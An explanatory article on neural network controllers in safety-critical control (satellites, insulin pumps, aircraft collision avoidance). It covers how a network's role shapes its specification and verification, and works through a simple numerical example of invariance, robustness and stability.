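# Neural network controllers in safety-critical control: how a network's function decides how it is designed and verified

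## What is a neural network controller?

A controller is the part of a machine that uses measurements to compute what the motors, valves or brakes should do next. Cruise control, for example, compares a car's speed with the speed the driver has set and adjusts the engine. Engineers call the controlled physical system the plant, whether it is a car, a satellite or the glucose level of a patient with diabetes. A neural network controller, or neural controller, uses a neural network for this computation. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure fits to data. Its output may be an action, such as a torque for a motor, or an advisory, such as an instruction to turn left.

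Each action changes the plant, which produces new measurements that lead to the next action. This cycle is called a closed loop. A boiler with a thermostat has one because it responds to the building's temperature, whereas a boiler on a timer runs for its set hours however warm the building is. Feedback lets cruise control hold a car's speed on hills. It also makes a controller hard to judge one output at a time, because a slightly wrong action changes the next situation, and so the next action.

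### Once round the loop

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automated emergency braking as its example. The car's sensors, such as a camera and a radar, produce raw data. A perception module turns the data into a list of nearby cars and cyclists, each with a position, a bounding box and a direction of motion. Planning software uses the list and the car's own speed to select a manoeuvre, in the worst case a full stop. The controller converts the manoeuvre into commands for the actuators (here the brakes), which slow the plant (the car itself). The process then repeats with new sensor readings.

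A neural network can sit almost anywhere between sensor and actuator. According to Rueß and Burton, developers often use neural networks for perception and leave planning to more traditional control software, though some use learning there too. They cite as an exception an experimental self-driving system from Nvidia that used an end-to-end network, meaning one network that maps raw sensor data directly to control actions. Perception modules and controllers need different specifications because a perception module has to describe the world correctly, while a controller has to keep the plant safe.

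*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful test in orbit of a neural network that controls a satellite's attitude, the direction in which it points. The small satellite used, InnoCube, runs estimation and control in separate software modules. The first module adds up gyroscope readings to estimate orientation and rotation rate, without a neural network. The second uses that estimate to compute torques for three reaction wheels, flywheels whose acceleration turns the satellite the other way. The neural network runs in this second module and can be swapped for InnoCube's conventional controller.

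### State, sampling and held actions

A plant's state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. For the satellite, these are its orientation, rotation rates and wheel speeds. A well-chosen state contains everything needed to predict what the plant will do next under a given action.

Digital controllers work in steps. At fixed intervals the controller reads the state, computes an action and holds that action constant until the next reading. InnoCube's control loop runs once a second. AIDANET, an insulin-dosing algorithm from the University of Virginia, adjusts the dose every five minutes, according to a trial listing on TrialX. With time cut into steps, the plant becomes a rule for getting from one state to the next:

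x⁺ = f(x, u)

Here x is the state now, u is the action, x⁺ is the state one step later, and f stands for the physics.

The plant keeps moving between samples. When Djebko and colleagues trained their network, they simulated the satellite's motion at ten steps per second while the network acted once per second. If a car's controller samples ten times a second, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels three metres on one brake command. A safety argument that covers only the sampling instants can leave out what happens within those three metres.

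### Inside the network

A feedforward network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and puts every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function σ:

h_new = σ(A·h_old + b)

The last layer usually leaves out σ. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For any input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.

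A ReLU network is thus made of flat pieces joined at their edges. This makes exact analysis possible, but the analysis takes a lot of computation because a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, even if most never occur. InnoCube's network uses SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. SiLU has no flat pieces, so an analysis has to put bounds on curves instead.

### Where neural controllers come from

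Classical control theory gives a known formula for the optimal controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, when a plant follows linear equations and the goal is to minimise a quadratic cost (El Mabsout, 2022, *Survey on safe robot control via learning*). Nonlinear plants with hard limits on their states and actions are more difficult, but model predictive control (MPC) can handle them. At every sample, MPC solves an optimisation over a short future, applies the first action of the resulting plan and discards the rest. This takes computing time at every step on the machine's own processor.

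One way to avoid that computation during operation is to run the MPC offline at many states, record its action at each, and train a network to imitate it. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, did this for a simulated chemical reactor whose state is four concentrations. They evaluated the MPC at about 6.4 million states and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. On the same laptop processor, the mean time per action fell from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds, and the longest from 85.79 to 1.85. The longest time matters because the controller must produce each action before the next sample. This reactor needs an action only every half minute, so the saving would matter more on a faster plant or a much cheaper chip. The method still requires heavy computation offline, and for a fixed spacing between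 training states, their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The paper mainly addresses a separate problem, which is whether the network also keeps the MPC's safety guarantees.

Memory can limit a controller as much as computing time does, and an insulin pump has little memory. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025) tested a version of AIDANET in which a small network replaces the MPC algorithm. The network needs 11 Kb of storage, down from roughly 3,500 Kb, according to the systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small doses were within 0.0317 units of insulin of the original algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra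 insulin is most dangerous. Six adults each used the system for a week, which is enough to show that the network runs on the hardware and doses sensibly, but far too little to measure how often rare dangerous events occur.

A network can also compress a lookup table. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers precomputed a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) in each of 120 million possible encounters with another aircraft. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that the table takes over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. Modern chips can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they compressed the table into a 2.4 MB network, well below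 the limit of about 120 MB for running on old hardware.

The best and second-best scores in the table are often close, so a small numerical error can swap them. A network trained with an ordinary squared-error objective matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. When Julian and colleagues put a heavier penalty on errors that tend to change the ranking, agreement rose to 90–94%.

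*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks that researchers most often use. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs, which makes 13,305 weights and constants, or about 53 KB. The networks matched the tables on 92–99% of the states where the right advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57–70% of the states that called for a manoeuvre. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Julian and colleagues, who used a table of a different size. A mismatch with the table does not necessarily mean a collision, and in simulations of millions of encounters, Julian and colleagues found that their network did better than the table on most safety and operational measures, but inaccuracy is still a concern in states that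 need a manoeuvre.

Boniol and colleagues also built an exact alternative, a binary decision diagram, which is a graph of yes-or-no tests. It reproduces every advisory in a 944 MB table using 1.8 to 2.8 MB, and it ran faster on average than the networks on every processor where they compared the two. It stores only the winning advisory, without the scores, so it cannot yet handle several intruding aircraft at once. For a single intruder, though, saving memory now looks like a weak reason to use a network.

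Reinforcement learning needs no existing controller to copy. The network acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. Djebko and colleagues trained the controller for the InnoCube satellite this way, giving the largest reward for pointing within about one degree of the target and penalties for rotating or drifting away. They varied the satellite's simulated inertia by up to 15% on each axis and added noise modelled on the real sensors, so that the network would not depend on one exact model. When the controller was first used in orbit, on 30 October 2025, the satellite came within one degree of its target on all axes after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the test. The error is relative to a gyroscope-based estimate of the satellite's orientation, since the satellite carries no star tracker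 to check that estimate against.

Djebko and colleagues used machine learning because classical attitude controllers take a long time to design and are sensitive to errors in the model. The flight shows that a network trained in simulation can point a real satellite. It is weaker evidence that the network performs better than a well-designed classical controller, because InnoCube's classical controller had modest requirements and its designers had not aimed for high performance.

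### What engineers mean by safe

A system is safety-critical if its failure can cause serious harm to people, property or the environment. Emergency braking is safety-critical because it can fail to activate when needed and let a collision happen, or activate when it isn't needed and cause one. Such a system has to be "sufficiently safe", as Rueß and Burton put it, rather than free of risk. How safe is sufficient depends on which risks a society accepts.

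Verification requires a specification, a statement of acceptable behaviour precise enough that any trajectory (the sequence of states over time) either meets it or breaks it. El Mabsout gives the example of an oven whose temperature must always stay below 400°F. Another specification could require the oven's temperature to eventually settle within 10 degrees of 200°F.

A reward function does not guarantee that a network will stay within a hard limit. InnoCube's first network was trained with no hard limit on rotation rate, but before the first test the team set a limit of 20 degrees per second on each axis. The network could have exceeded that limit on a large turn while still receiving a high reward. A separate monitor could switch the network off, and the team later trained it further with the new limits included.

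*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of checking a controller against its specification. Verification tries to prove that the specification holds, while falsification searches for a trajectory that breaks it. If the oven must stay below 400°F, one simulated run that reaches 405°F shows that the controller violates the specification, but ten thousand runs below 400°F don't prove that the next one will stay below it too.

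Verification has to cover all trajectories at once, usually by computing with sets. Suppose the oven can actually reach any temperature from 180 to 390°F, given all permitted starting temperatures and disturbances. A tool that returns the range 170 to 398°F has computed an over-approximation, a set that is easier to compute and certain to contain the true one. The oven is then safe. If the tool returns 170 to 410°F, it is unclear whether the excess is real or an artefact of the method. According to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, a "safe" result can be trusted if it comes from over-approximation, and an "unsafe" result if it comes from simulation. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, likewise treats falsification as a sampling technique and the computation of reachable states as a formal method.

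A method is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, given its model of the plant. If the real oven heats up faster than the model's equations predict, a sound proof is still correct about the model, but the oven may be unsafe.

### The running example

The running example is a plant whose state is a single number x, its distance from where it should be:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w

The action is u, and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. Without control, u is zero, an offset grows by a fifth at every step apart from the disturbance, and the plant drifts away. The control law u = −0.7x pushes back in proportion to the offset. Two ReLU units can compute it exactly, as −0.7·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, −x), so it also counts as a very small neural controller. Putting it into the plant equation gives the closed loop:

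x⁺ = 0.5x + w

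## Why does a network's function change how it is designed safely?

Suppose the plant in the running example must stay within a distance of 1 from its target. Under the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w, an offset of up to 1 becomes at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 after one step, so a plant that starts inside the limit never leaves it. This calculation covers every permitted starting point and disturbance, but no comparable calculation is available for a network that detects cars in camera images.

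The right evidence for a network's safety depends on what the network does, because a safety proof needs a specification and not every function can be specified mathematically. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a car, so developers specify a perception module through example data and judge it by its error rates. A controller usually takes in a few physical quantities, and a model of the plant predicts the effect of its actions, so engineers can state safety mathematically for the closed loop.

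### Why requirements stop short of the network

Aviation engineers normally work from the top down. They start with a requirement for the whole system, such as a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. They refine it into a correct and complete specification for each item (a piece of hardware or software), and then show that every item meets its specification. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that this procedure does not work when an item is a neural network.

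Proving that a network behaves exactly as expected can be difficult for two reasons. First, the expected behaviour is usually defined only by a set of example inputs and their correct outputs, which leaves its behaviour on all other inputs unspecified. Second, even if a complete specification exists, training does not guarantee that the network meets it, so the proof may fail because the network does not behave as specified. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, often disagree with their lookup tables when a manoeuvre is needed.

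Clavière and colleagues propose proving the requirement for the whole system without an item-level specification, so the network matters only through its effect on the system's trajectories. For ACAS Xu, the requirement is that the other aircraft never comes within 500 feet. This means √(x² + y²) ≥ 500 at all times, where x and y give its position relative to the aircraft carrying the system. A physical model predicts how the two aircraft move under each of the five advisories, and the analysis computes an over-approximation of the set of states they can reach.

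A control network itself is often no better specified than a perception network. But its outputs act on a plant whose behaviour engineers can calculate, so they can set the requirement on the plant's behaviour instead of the network's.

### Specifying perception by example

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how learned components change the usual engineering process by replacing a written functional specification with a set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on assuming that the network behaves sensibly between the examples. For large vision models, it is unclear how to specify even "that there is a car in an image".

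Developers use machine learning for perception because they have no concise statement of which output belongs to which input, as Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control*. Even a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers. A person can say whether the image shows a car, but can't write that judgement as a formula over those numbers.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) tries to get around this for a network from Audi that turns camera images into the next waypoint and direction for a car. The network should never output a strong left turn when the road bends strongly to the right. The steering condition is simple to write in terms of the output, but the road condition is practically impossible to write in terms of pixels, so the method learns it instead. People label images by whether the road bends right,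 and a second, small network learns to predict the labels from values in the last layers of the Audi network. A solver then searches for values in those layers that make the second network classify the road as bending right while the Audi network steers left.

The search covers only a region built around the values recorded on the training images, to exclude values that no real image would produce. On the road, a monitor has to warn whenever a value falls outside that region. With data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, the method proved, under these assumptions, that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. It couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight there. For other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lane, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contained the relevant information.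 The proof also assumes that the second network recognises every bend. If it misses some, the guarantee becomes statistical, because the specification then has its own error rate.

The National Academies conclude that, in practice, developers have to rely on testing. They measure error rates, check whether the tests cover the intended operating conditions, and look for false cues, such as background snow that a classifier uses to tell bears from dogs. The error rate will never be zero, because distant objects are ambiguous, fog and darkness degrade images, training favours common cases over rare ones, and people mislabel images. The National Academies therefore recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting an accuracy target and a data requirement for each, and having a separate team collect the test data. The rest of the system also has to allow for errors. For example,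 if a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and approach until it can.

Even a careful test programme depends on assumptions. Test and training images come from the same pool of labelled examples, so both can lack the same rare situation. The National Academies find that some of the assumptions behind learned components "cannot be checked prior to deployment", especially for detectors that should recognise unfamiliar inputs. They also find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives rare events little weight.

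Testing whole vehicles on the road avoids some of these assumptions but requires driving enormous distances. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Any change to the code also invalidates the evidence.

Testers also cannot save effort by trying only the hardest situations. Sifakis (2026) notes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous vehicle may get through a complex intersection but still fail at a simpler one.

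### What a plant model adds

Sifakis calls a system "technical" if a mathematical relation between its inputs and outputs can define correct behaviour without human interpretation. His example is a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed command. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) reports that neural controllers with structured inputs of this kind, such as position and velocity, usually have only a few fully connected layers, which makes them relatively straightforward to verify. Few closed-loop studies handle camera images directly.

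Small inputs alone would not be enough, because a controller can look reasonable at every state and still be dangerous in the loop. If a network in the running example learns u = −2.3x, it always pushes towards the target, but the closed loop becomes x⁺ = −1.1x + w. The plant overshoots at every step and lands a tenth further away on the other side, eventually exceeding any limit. The National Academies warn that although reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers for complex plants, relying on them may lead to this kind of unstable behaviour and to crashes. An error rate over single actions would miss the instability, which follows directly from the plant equation.

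Sifakis doubts that mathematical proofs can do much for learned systems. He thinks existing proofs cover only restricted properties, such as robustness to small input changes, and provide no basis for verifying the safety of a whole system. This is a fair description of a self-driving car in traffic, where the perception module and other drivers' behaviour are both hard to model, but it is too sweeping for a small controller with a good plant model. For example, the method of Clavière and colleagues analyses the networks and the aircraft together, and can return a proof of safety for the modelled encounter.

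### Five functions

Networks in control systems do more than the two jobs of describing the world and choosing an action. The table compares five functions.

| Function of the network | Available specification | Design method | Possible evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the state | Labelled examples, sometimes a limit on the error | Supervised training, with data chosen for each scenario | Error rates on separate test data; proofs for sets of images near known ones | Large errors in rare or unfamiliar conditions |
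| Copying a known control law | The law's action at any state | Training on the law's actions, including at states it seldom visits | A bound on the difference from the law, followed by a closed-loop proof | Small differences that lead to states missing from the data |
| Choosing actions with no law to copy | Limits on the plant's trajectories | Reinforcement learning, ideally together with a safety certificate | A closed-loop proof for a plant model; falsification | High reward for unintended behaviour; instability |
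| Advising a person or setting targets for another loop | Limits on trajectories, plus assumptions about the response | Design with the person or inner loop in the model | A closed-loop proof that covers every assumed response | Late or partial responses |
| Mapping raw sensor data to actions (end-to-end) | Limits on trajectories, but no complete description of the possible images | Imitation of a driver, or reinforcement learning in a simulator | Benchmarks and test drives; proofs for small networks and narrow families of images | Failure in untested visual conditions |

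When a network copies a control law, developers can use the law to compute the right action at any state, whereas they have no comparable formula for the right label of a photograph. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea outside physical control. Its tool derives specifications from the conventional algorithms that networks replace in video streaming and internet congestion control, and it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in leading networks.

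A network trained to copy a controller can match its training data perfectly and still fail. Suppose the control law u = −0.7x has kept the plant exactly on target during a calm period, so every record shows an offset of 0 and an action of 0. A network that always outputs 0 reproduces these records without error. But when that network controls the plant, an offset of 0.1 grows by a fifth at each step and exceeds 0.6 after ten steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the error on the original controller's data from the error along the copy's own trajectories.

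*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the gap between these errors can grow exponentially with time even when the plant and the original controller are both stable. The result holds for any training method that produces a certain class of smooth policies. The paper also shows that copying avoids the problem if the recorded states are sufficiently spread out, so developers should record the original controller's actions away from its usual path. They also need to check the copy in the loop, where *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found collision-avoidance networks to be unsafe.

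A network that learns without an existing control law to copy has only a reward function to guide it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. The network may exploit a loophole in the reward, as when a data-traffic controller increases throughput by violating delay limits. Or it may exploit a fault in the simulator and learn behavior that is physically impossible. One response is to replace the hand-made reward with the requirement itself. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) does this with temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always below 400°F" or "eventually within 10 degrees of 200°F". This removes the mismatch between reward and requirement, though the formula can still omit something the designers wanted.

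Another response is to train the controller together with its proof. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) point out that learned controllers don't come with closed-loop guarantees, so the training has to produce them. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, they train a controller alongside a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which all trajectories draw closer together.

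If a network only gives advice, the closed loop includes whoever receives it. VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system, uses a network to advise pilots to climb or descend. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) analysed it assuming that a pilot may be following any advisory from the last three seconds, and found that safety was no longer guaranteed. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below an intruder and the network advises it to descend. A pilot still following an older advisory climbs instead and passes above the intruder, so the network switches its advice to "climb". The pilot may then follow the outdated advice to descend, and the cycle can repeat until the aircraft nearly collide.

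*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) shows that a rule against reversing the advice more than once removes these near-collisions from the analysis. The fix does not require a more accurate network. The same reasoning applies when a network sets a target speed and a conventional cruise control has to reach it. If the proof assumes that the car reaches the new speed at once, it leaves out the seconds when the car is still going too fast.

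### How far the argument holds

Learned controllers depend on their training data, as perception modules do, but a closed-loop safety proof applies to the finished network regardless of how it was trained. Poor data may produce a controller that performs badly or that no method can prove safe. If the plant model is correct, however, poor data can't cause a sound method to certify an unsafe controller. A perception module has no comparable check, because its correct outputs are defined only by labelled examples.

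The plant model is a more serious weakness, because a proof holds only for the model, which is often simplified, as *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) points out. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simple example from Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine has a limited oxygen supply. The paper used shields, which are filters that block actions that would break a safety rule. When oxygen ran out faster than in their model, ordinary shields failed, while shields based on a corrected model succeeded in every evaluation.

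Still, engineers can calculate how much model error a proof tolerates and compare that margin with measurements of the real plant. In the running example, the model has an uncontrolled offset growing by a factor of 1.2 per step. If the true factor is 1.6, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.9x + w, and an offset of 1 is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 after one step. The proof therefore holds for any growth factor from 1.2 to 1.6, but fails at 1.7. The assumption that the test images are representative has no such margin.

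The claim that nobody can specify perception also needs qualification, since some useful properties of perception are easy to state. One of them follows from the controller's needs. Let the perception module in the running example report x + e, where e is its error. The controller then applies u = −0.7(x + e), and the closed loop becomes:

x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.7e + w

To keep the plant within 1 of its target, 0.5 + 0.7|e| + 0.1 must not exceed 1, so an error of up to about 0.57 is always acceptable. An average error rate isn't enough to show that the module meets this requirement, because a single reading that is wrong by 2 moves a plant from its target to a distance of 1.4, give or take the disturbance.

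Rueß and Burton propose a general form of this backward derivation. The designer starts with the safe set, works out which inputs lead the controller to keep the plant inside it, and requires the perception module to supply only those inputs. They present this as an initial idea that still needs testing on real systems. The remaining difficulty is to show that the module meets the requirement for every image it could receive, since nobody can write down the full set of those images.

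Existing proofs avoid this problem by starting from particular images. Luo and Liu verify networks that locate keypoints, such as fixed points on a parked aircraft. Their method takes an image with known keypoints and several altered versions of it, and can prove that the errors of all keypoints together stay within a chosen limit for every blend of these images. The guarantee covers variations on a known image but doesn't extend to a new aircraft at a new airport.

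Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, aim to connect an error bound of this kind to a controller. Their perception example was a small network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits as odd or even. They had to study the control problem separately because the method's efficiency was limited. They also assume that the perception module is exactly right when the image is undisturbed.

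Some researchers analyze larger networks by accepting a weaker link between their results and the real world. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write specifications in terms of human concepts and use CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to connect those concepts to an image classifier's internal representations. The result therefore depends on how well CLIP represents the concepts. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses the perception module's measured classification errors to analyze the whole system, without verifying the module itself. Earlier proofs typically assumed perfect perception.

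Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use data to estimate which true states could have produced a given reading, and have the controller act on the riskiest of them. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, this method preserved safety in 33. In the other 12, the estimated set of states did not fully match the perception module's real errors. The control side of such a system has mature tools, but their results are only as reliable as the error bound used for perception.

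End-to-end networks put the most strain on the argument, because they have no separate estimate of the state to which an error limit could apply. The requirement on the car remains, however, and Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, convert it into a limit on steering. Their simulated car is 2.164 metres wide and drives in a 3.5-metre lane, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. A constant steering error Δδ, in radians, moves the car sideways by about

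y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and T the time for which the error lasts. At 20 miles per hour, with T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin.

Ghalan and colleagues also need a set of images that a verifier can handle. From each of many camera positions, they render one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and consider every blend of the two. The images from each position then vary with a single number, the strength of the disturbance, instead of thousands of independent pixels. The verifier bounds the steering change over all strengths, and they compare its average along the route with the limit. On a simulated highway, the results agreed with test drives in all eight combinations of network and condition, although the two with clear weather were trivial. On a second road, two combinations that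 had passed their test drives failed verification, because verification allows the fog or darkness to change from one camera position to the next.

Results from the second road also show that a value within the limit does not guarantee safe driving. For a network trained only on clear images, the average steering change was 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 1.01 at 41% fog strength. Ghalan and colleagues interpret this as a failure hidden between test cases, but the car left its lane on every lap in full fog, where the calculated value was within the limit. The calculation averages errors along the route, measures them against the network's own steering in clear weather, and uses a value of T fitted to earlier drives. The networks were also small, with about 5,000 to 102,000 ReLU units.

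For larger end-to-end systems, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence still consists mainly of benchmark results, and expects that practical systems will need runtime mechanisms to monitor or constrain the network. *Argus* (2025) notes that end-to-end systems lack the explicit safety boundaries of modular ones. Designers can recover some of the modular structure by using a model that outputs more than driving commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model that also outputs detected obstacles, lane estimates and the car's speed, which go to a separate safety layer. But the driving command can be wrong even when the detections are right, so a safety layer has to check the command as well.

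## Which closed-loop properties count as safety?

So far, the running example has counted as safe if the plant stays within 1 of its target. Control theory usually defines safety in this form, with designers specifying a set of unsafe states, the unsafe set, that no trajectory may enter. Research on neural controllers also deals with plants that must settle at a target or reach a goal in time. Those properties contribute to safety when failing them would do harm, but they don't by themselves keep the plant out of the unsafe set.

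### Avoiding danger for a fixed time

Let X₀ be the set of permitted starting states, D the unsafe set and x_t the state after t steps. The closed loop avoids danger for T steps if:

x_t ∉ D for every x₀ in X₀ and every t from 0 to T

In collision avoidance, D is a zone around the other aircraft. *Closing the Loop* (2026) also allows D to change from step to step, which suits a moving obstacle.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, is a standard test case. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the version used in an annual competition for verification tools. The gap must be at least 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the following car's speed in metres per second, so the minimum at 30 m/s is 52 metres. The following car starts at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres behind a lead car travelling at about 32 m/s. The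 lead car then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s², and the gap must not fall below the minimum for five seconds. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that it does not for a small neural controller, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because a car that ignored the lead car and held 30 m/s would also pass. The lead car starts faster, and its braking takes a moment to build up. The gap starts at 79 metres and after t seconds is roughly 78.5 + 3t − t² metres, ignoring air drag. It is still about 68 metres after five seconds, falls below 52 metres just before seven seconds, and reaches zero a little after ten. The proof therefore rules out a network that speeds up dangerously, but it doesn't show that the network brakes when it has to.

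### Staying safe for ever

An invariant set removes the time limit. A set S is invariant if:

x₀ ∈ S implies x_t ∈ S for every t ≥ 0

According to *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022), invariance of a set S is a special case of avoidance, in which the plant may start anywhere in S and everything outside S is unsafe. To show that a plant starting in X₀ never enters the unsafe set D, it is enough to find an invariant set that contains all of X₀ and none of D.

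In the running example, if |x| is at most r, it is at most 0.5r + 0.1 after one step. The interval |x| ≤ 0.2 is invariant because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, but |x| ≤ 0.1 is not, because a plant at 0.1 can move to 0.15. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this calculation. If an energy-like function of the state shrinks by a fraction κ at each step, and a disturbance adds at most ν, then the set where the function is at most ν/κ is invariant. Here the function is |x|, κ is 0.5 and ν is 0.1, so the bound is again 0.2.

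The states within a given limit usually don't form an invariant set, because the system can start within the limit and later exceed it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, the states that meet every constraint now, from the safe set, the states from which the closed loop will always meet them. Its example is a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, so it is in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set because it would need about 125 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

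The same thing happens in the running example if the actuator can push by at most 0.2 per step. At x = 0.5, a full push against the worst disturbance gives 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the plant just holds its position. At x = 0.6, the same push and disturbance move the plant to 0.62, and if the disturbance continues, the plant passes 1 after nine steps. No controller can prevent this. The constraint set is |x| ≤ 1, but the largest set that any controller can make invariant is |x| ≤ 0.5. Control theorists call this largest set the viability kernel.

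Invariance therefore depends on the controller and the actuator as well as the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that it has no meaning until a controller is chosen. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding a large invariant set is often the hardest part of the work, especially when actuators have limits.

### Which disturbances count

A property is robust to bounded disturbance if it holds for every permitted sequence of disturbances. For example, a plant that starts in the interval |x| ≤ 0.2 stays there under disturbances of up to 0.1. Under the same disturbances, a plant that starts at x = 1 is certain to get close to that interval, because |x| is at most 0.6 after one step, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. If the only requirement is to keep |x| ≤ 1, the loop tolerates disturbances of up to 0.5, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.

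A pilot's response to the climb and descend advisories of VerticalCAS also counts as a disturbance. The competition lets the pilot choose among several accelerations that fit each advisory. In one scenario, the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below. Sasaki and colleagues report a proof that the aircraft stays out of the danger zone for ten seconds if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. With the same network, the aircraft enters the zone if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings it closer to the intruder.

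### Stability is a different property

A closed loop is asymptotically stable at a target state x* if trajectories that start close to x* stay close and converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the plant converges:

R = {x₀ : x_t → x* as t → ∞}

With the weak actuator and no disturbance, the region of attraction in the running example is |x| < 1. From 0.9, the plant moves to 0.88, then 0.856, and eventually to 0. If it starts at 1, it stays there, and if it starts any farther from 0, it diverges.

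A stable loop can still be unsafe. An oven that should settle at 380°F and must never exceed 400°F breaks its limit if it peaks at 410°F before settling. In the running example, with a strong actuator and no disturbance, the law u = −2.1x gives the closed loop x⁺ = −0.9x, which converges from every starting state. But if there is a wall at −0.5, a plant that starts at 0.8 hits it on the first step, because its next state would be −0.72.

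A safe loop can also fail to settle. If a thermostat keeps an oven cycling between 195 and 205°F, the temperature never converges to 200°F, but it stays far below 400°F. In the running example, u = −2.2x gives x⁺ = −x, so without disturbance, a plant that starts at 0.8 swings between 0.8 and −0.8 indefinitely and stays within the limit of 1.

The two properties are still related. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an asymptotically stable set is always invariant. But that set may be only the target, which doesn't help a plant that starts elsewhere. For some plants, losing stability is itself dangerous. El Mabsout gives the example of a Segway-like robot, which falls over and can injure its rider if the controller lets its tilt grow.

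Many plants must both converge and stay within their constraints. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) studies the set of starting states from which a plant does both. For the loop x⁺ = −0.9x with the constraint x ≥ −0.5, the ordinary region of attraction is the whole real line, but the safe region runs only from −0.5 to about 0.56.

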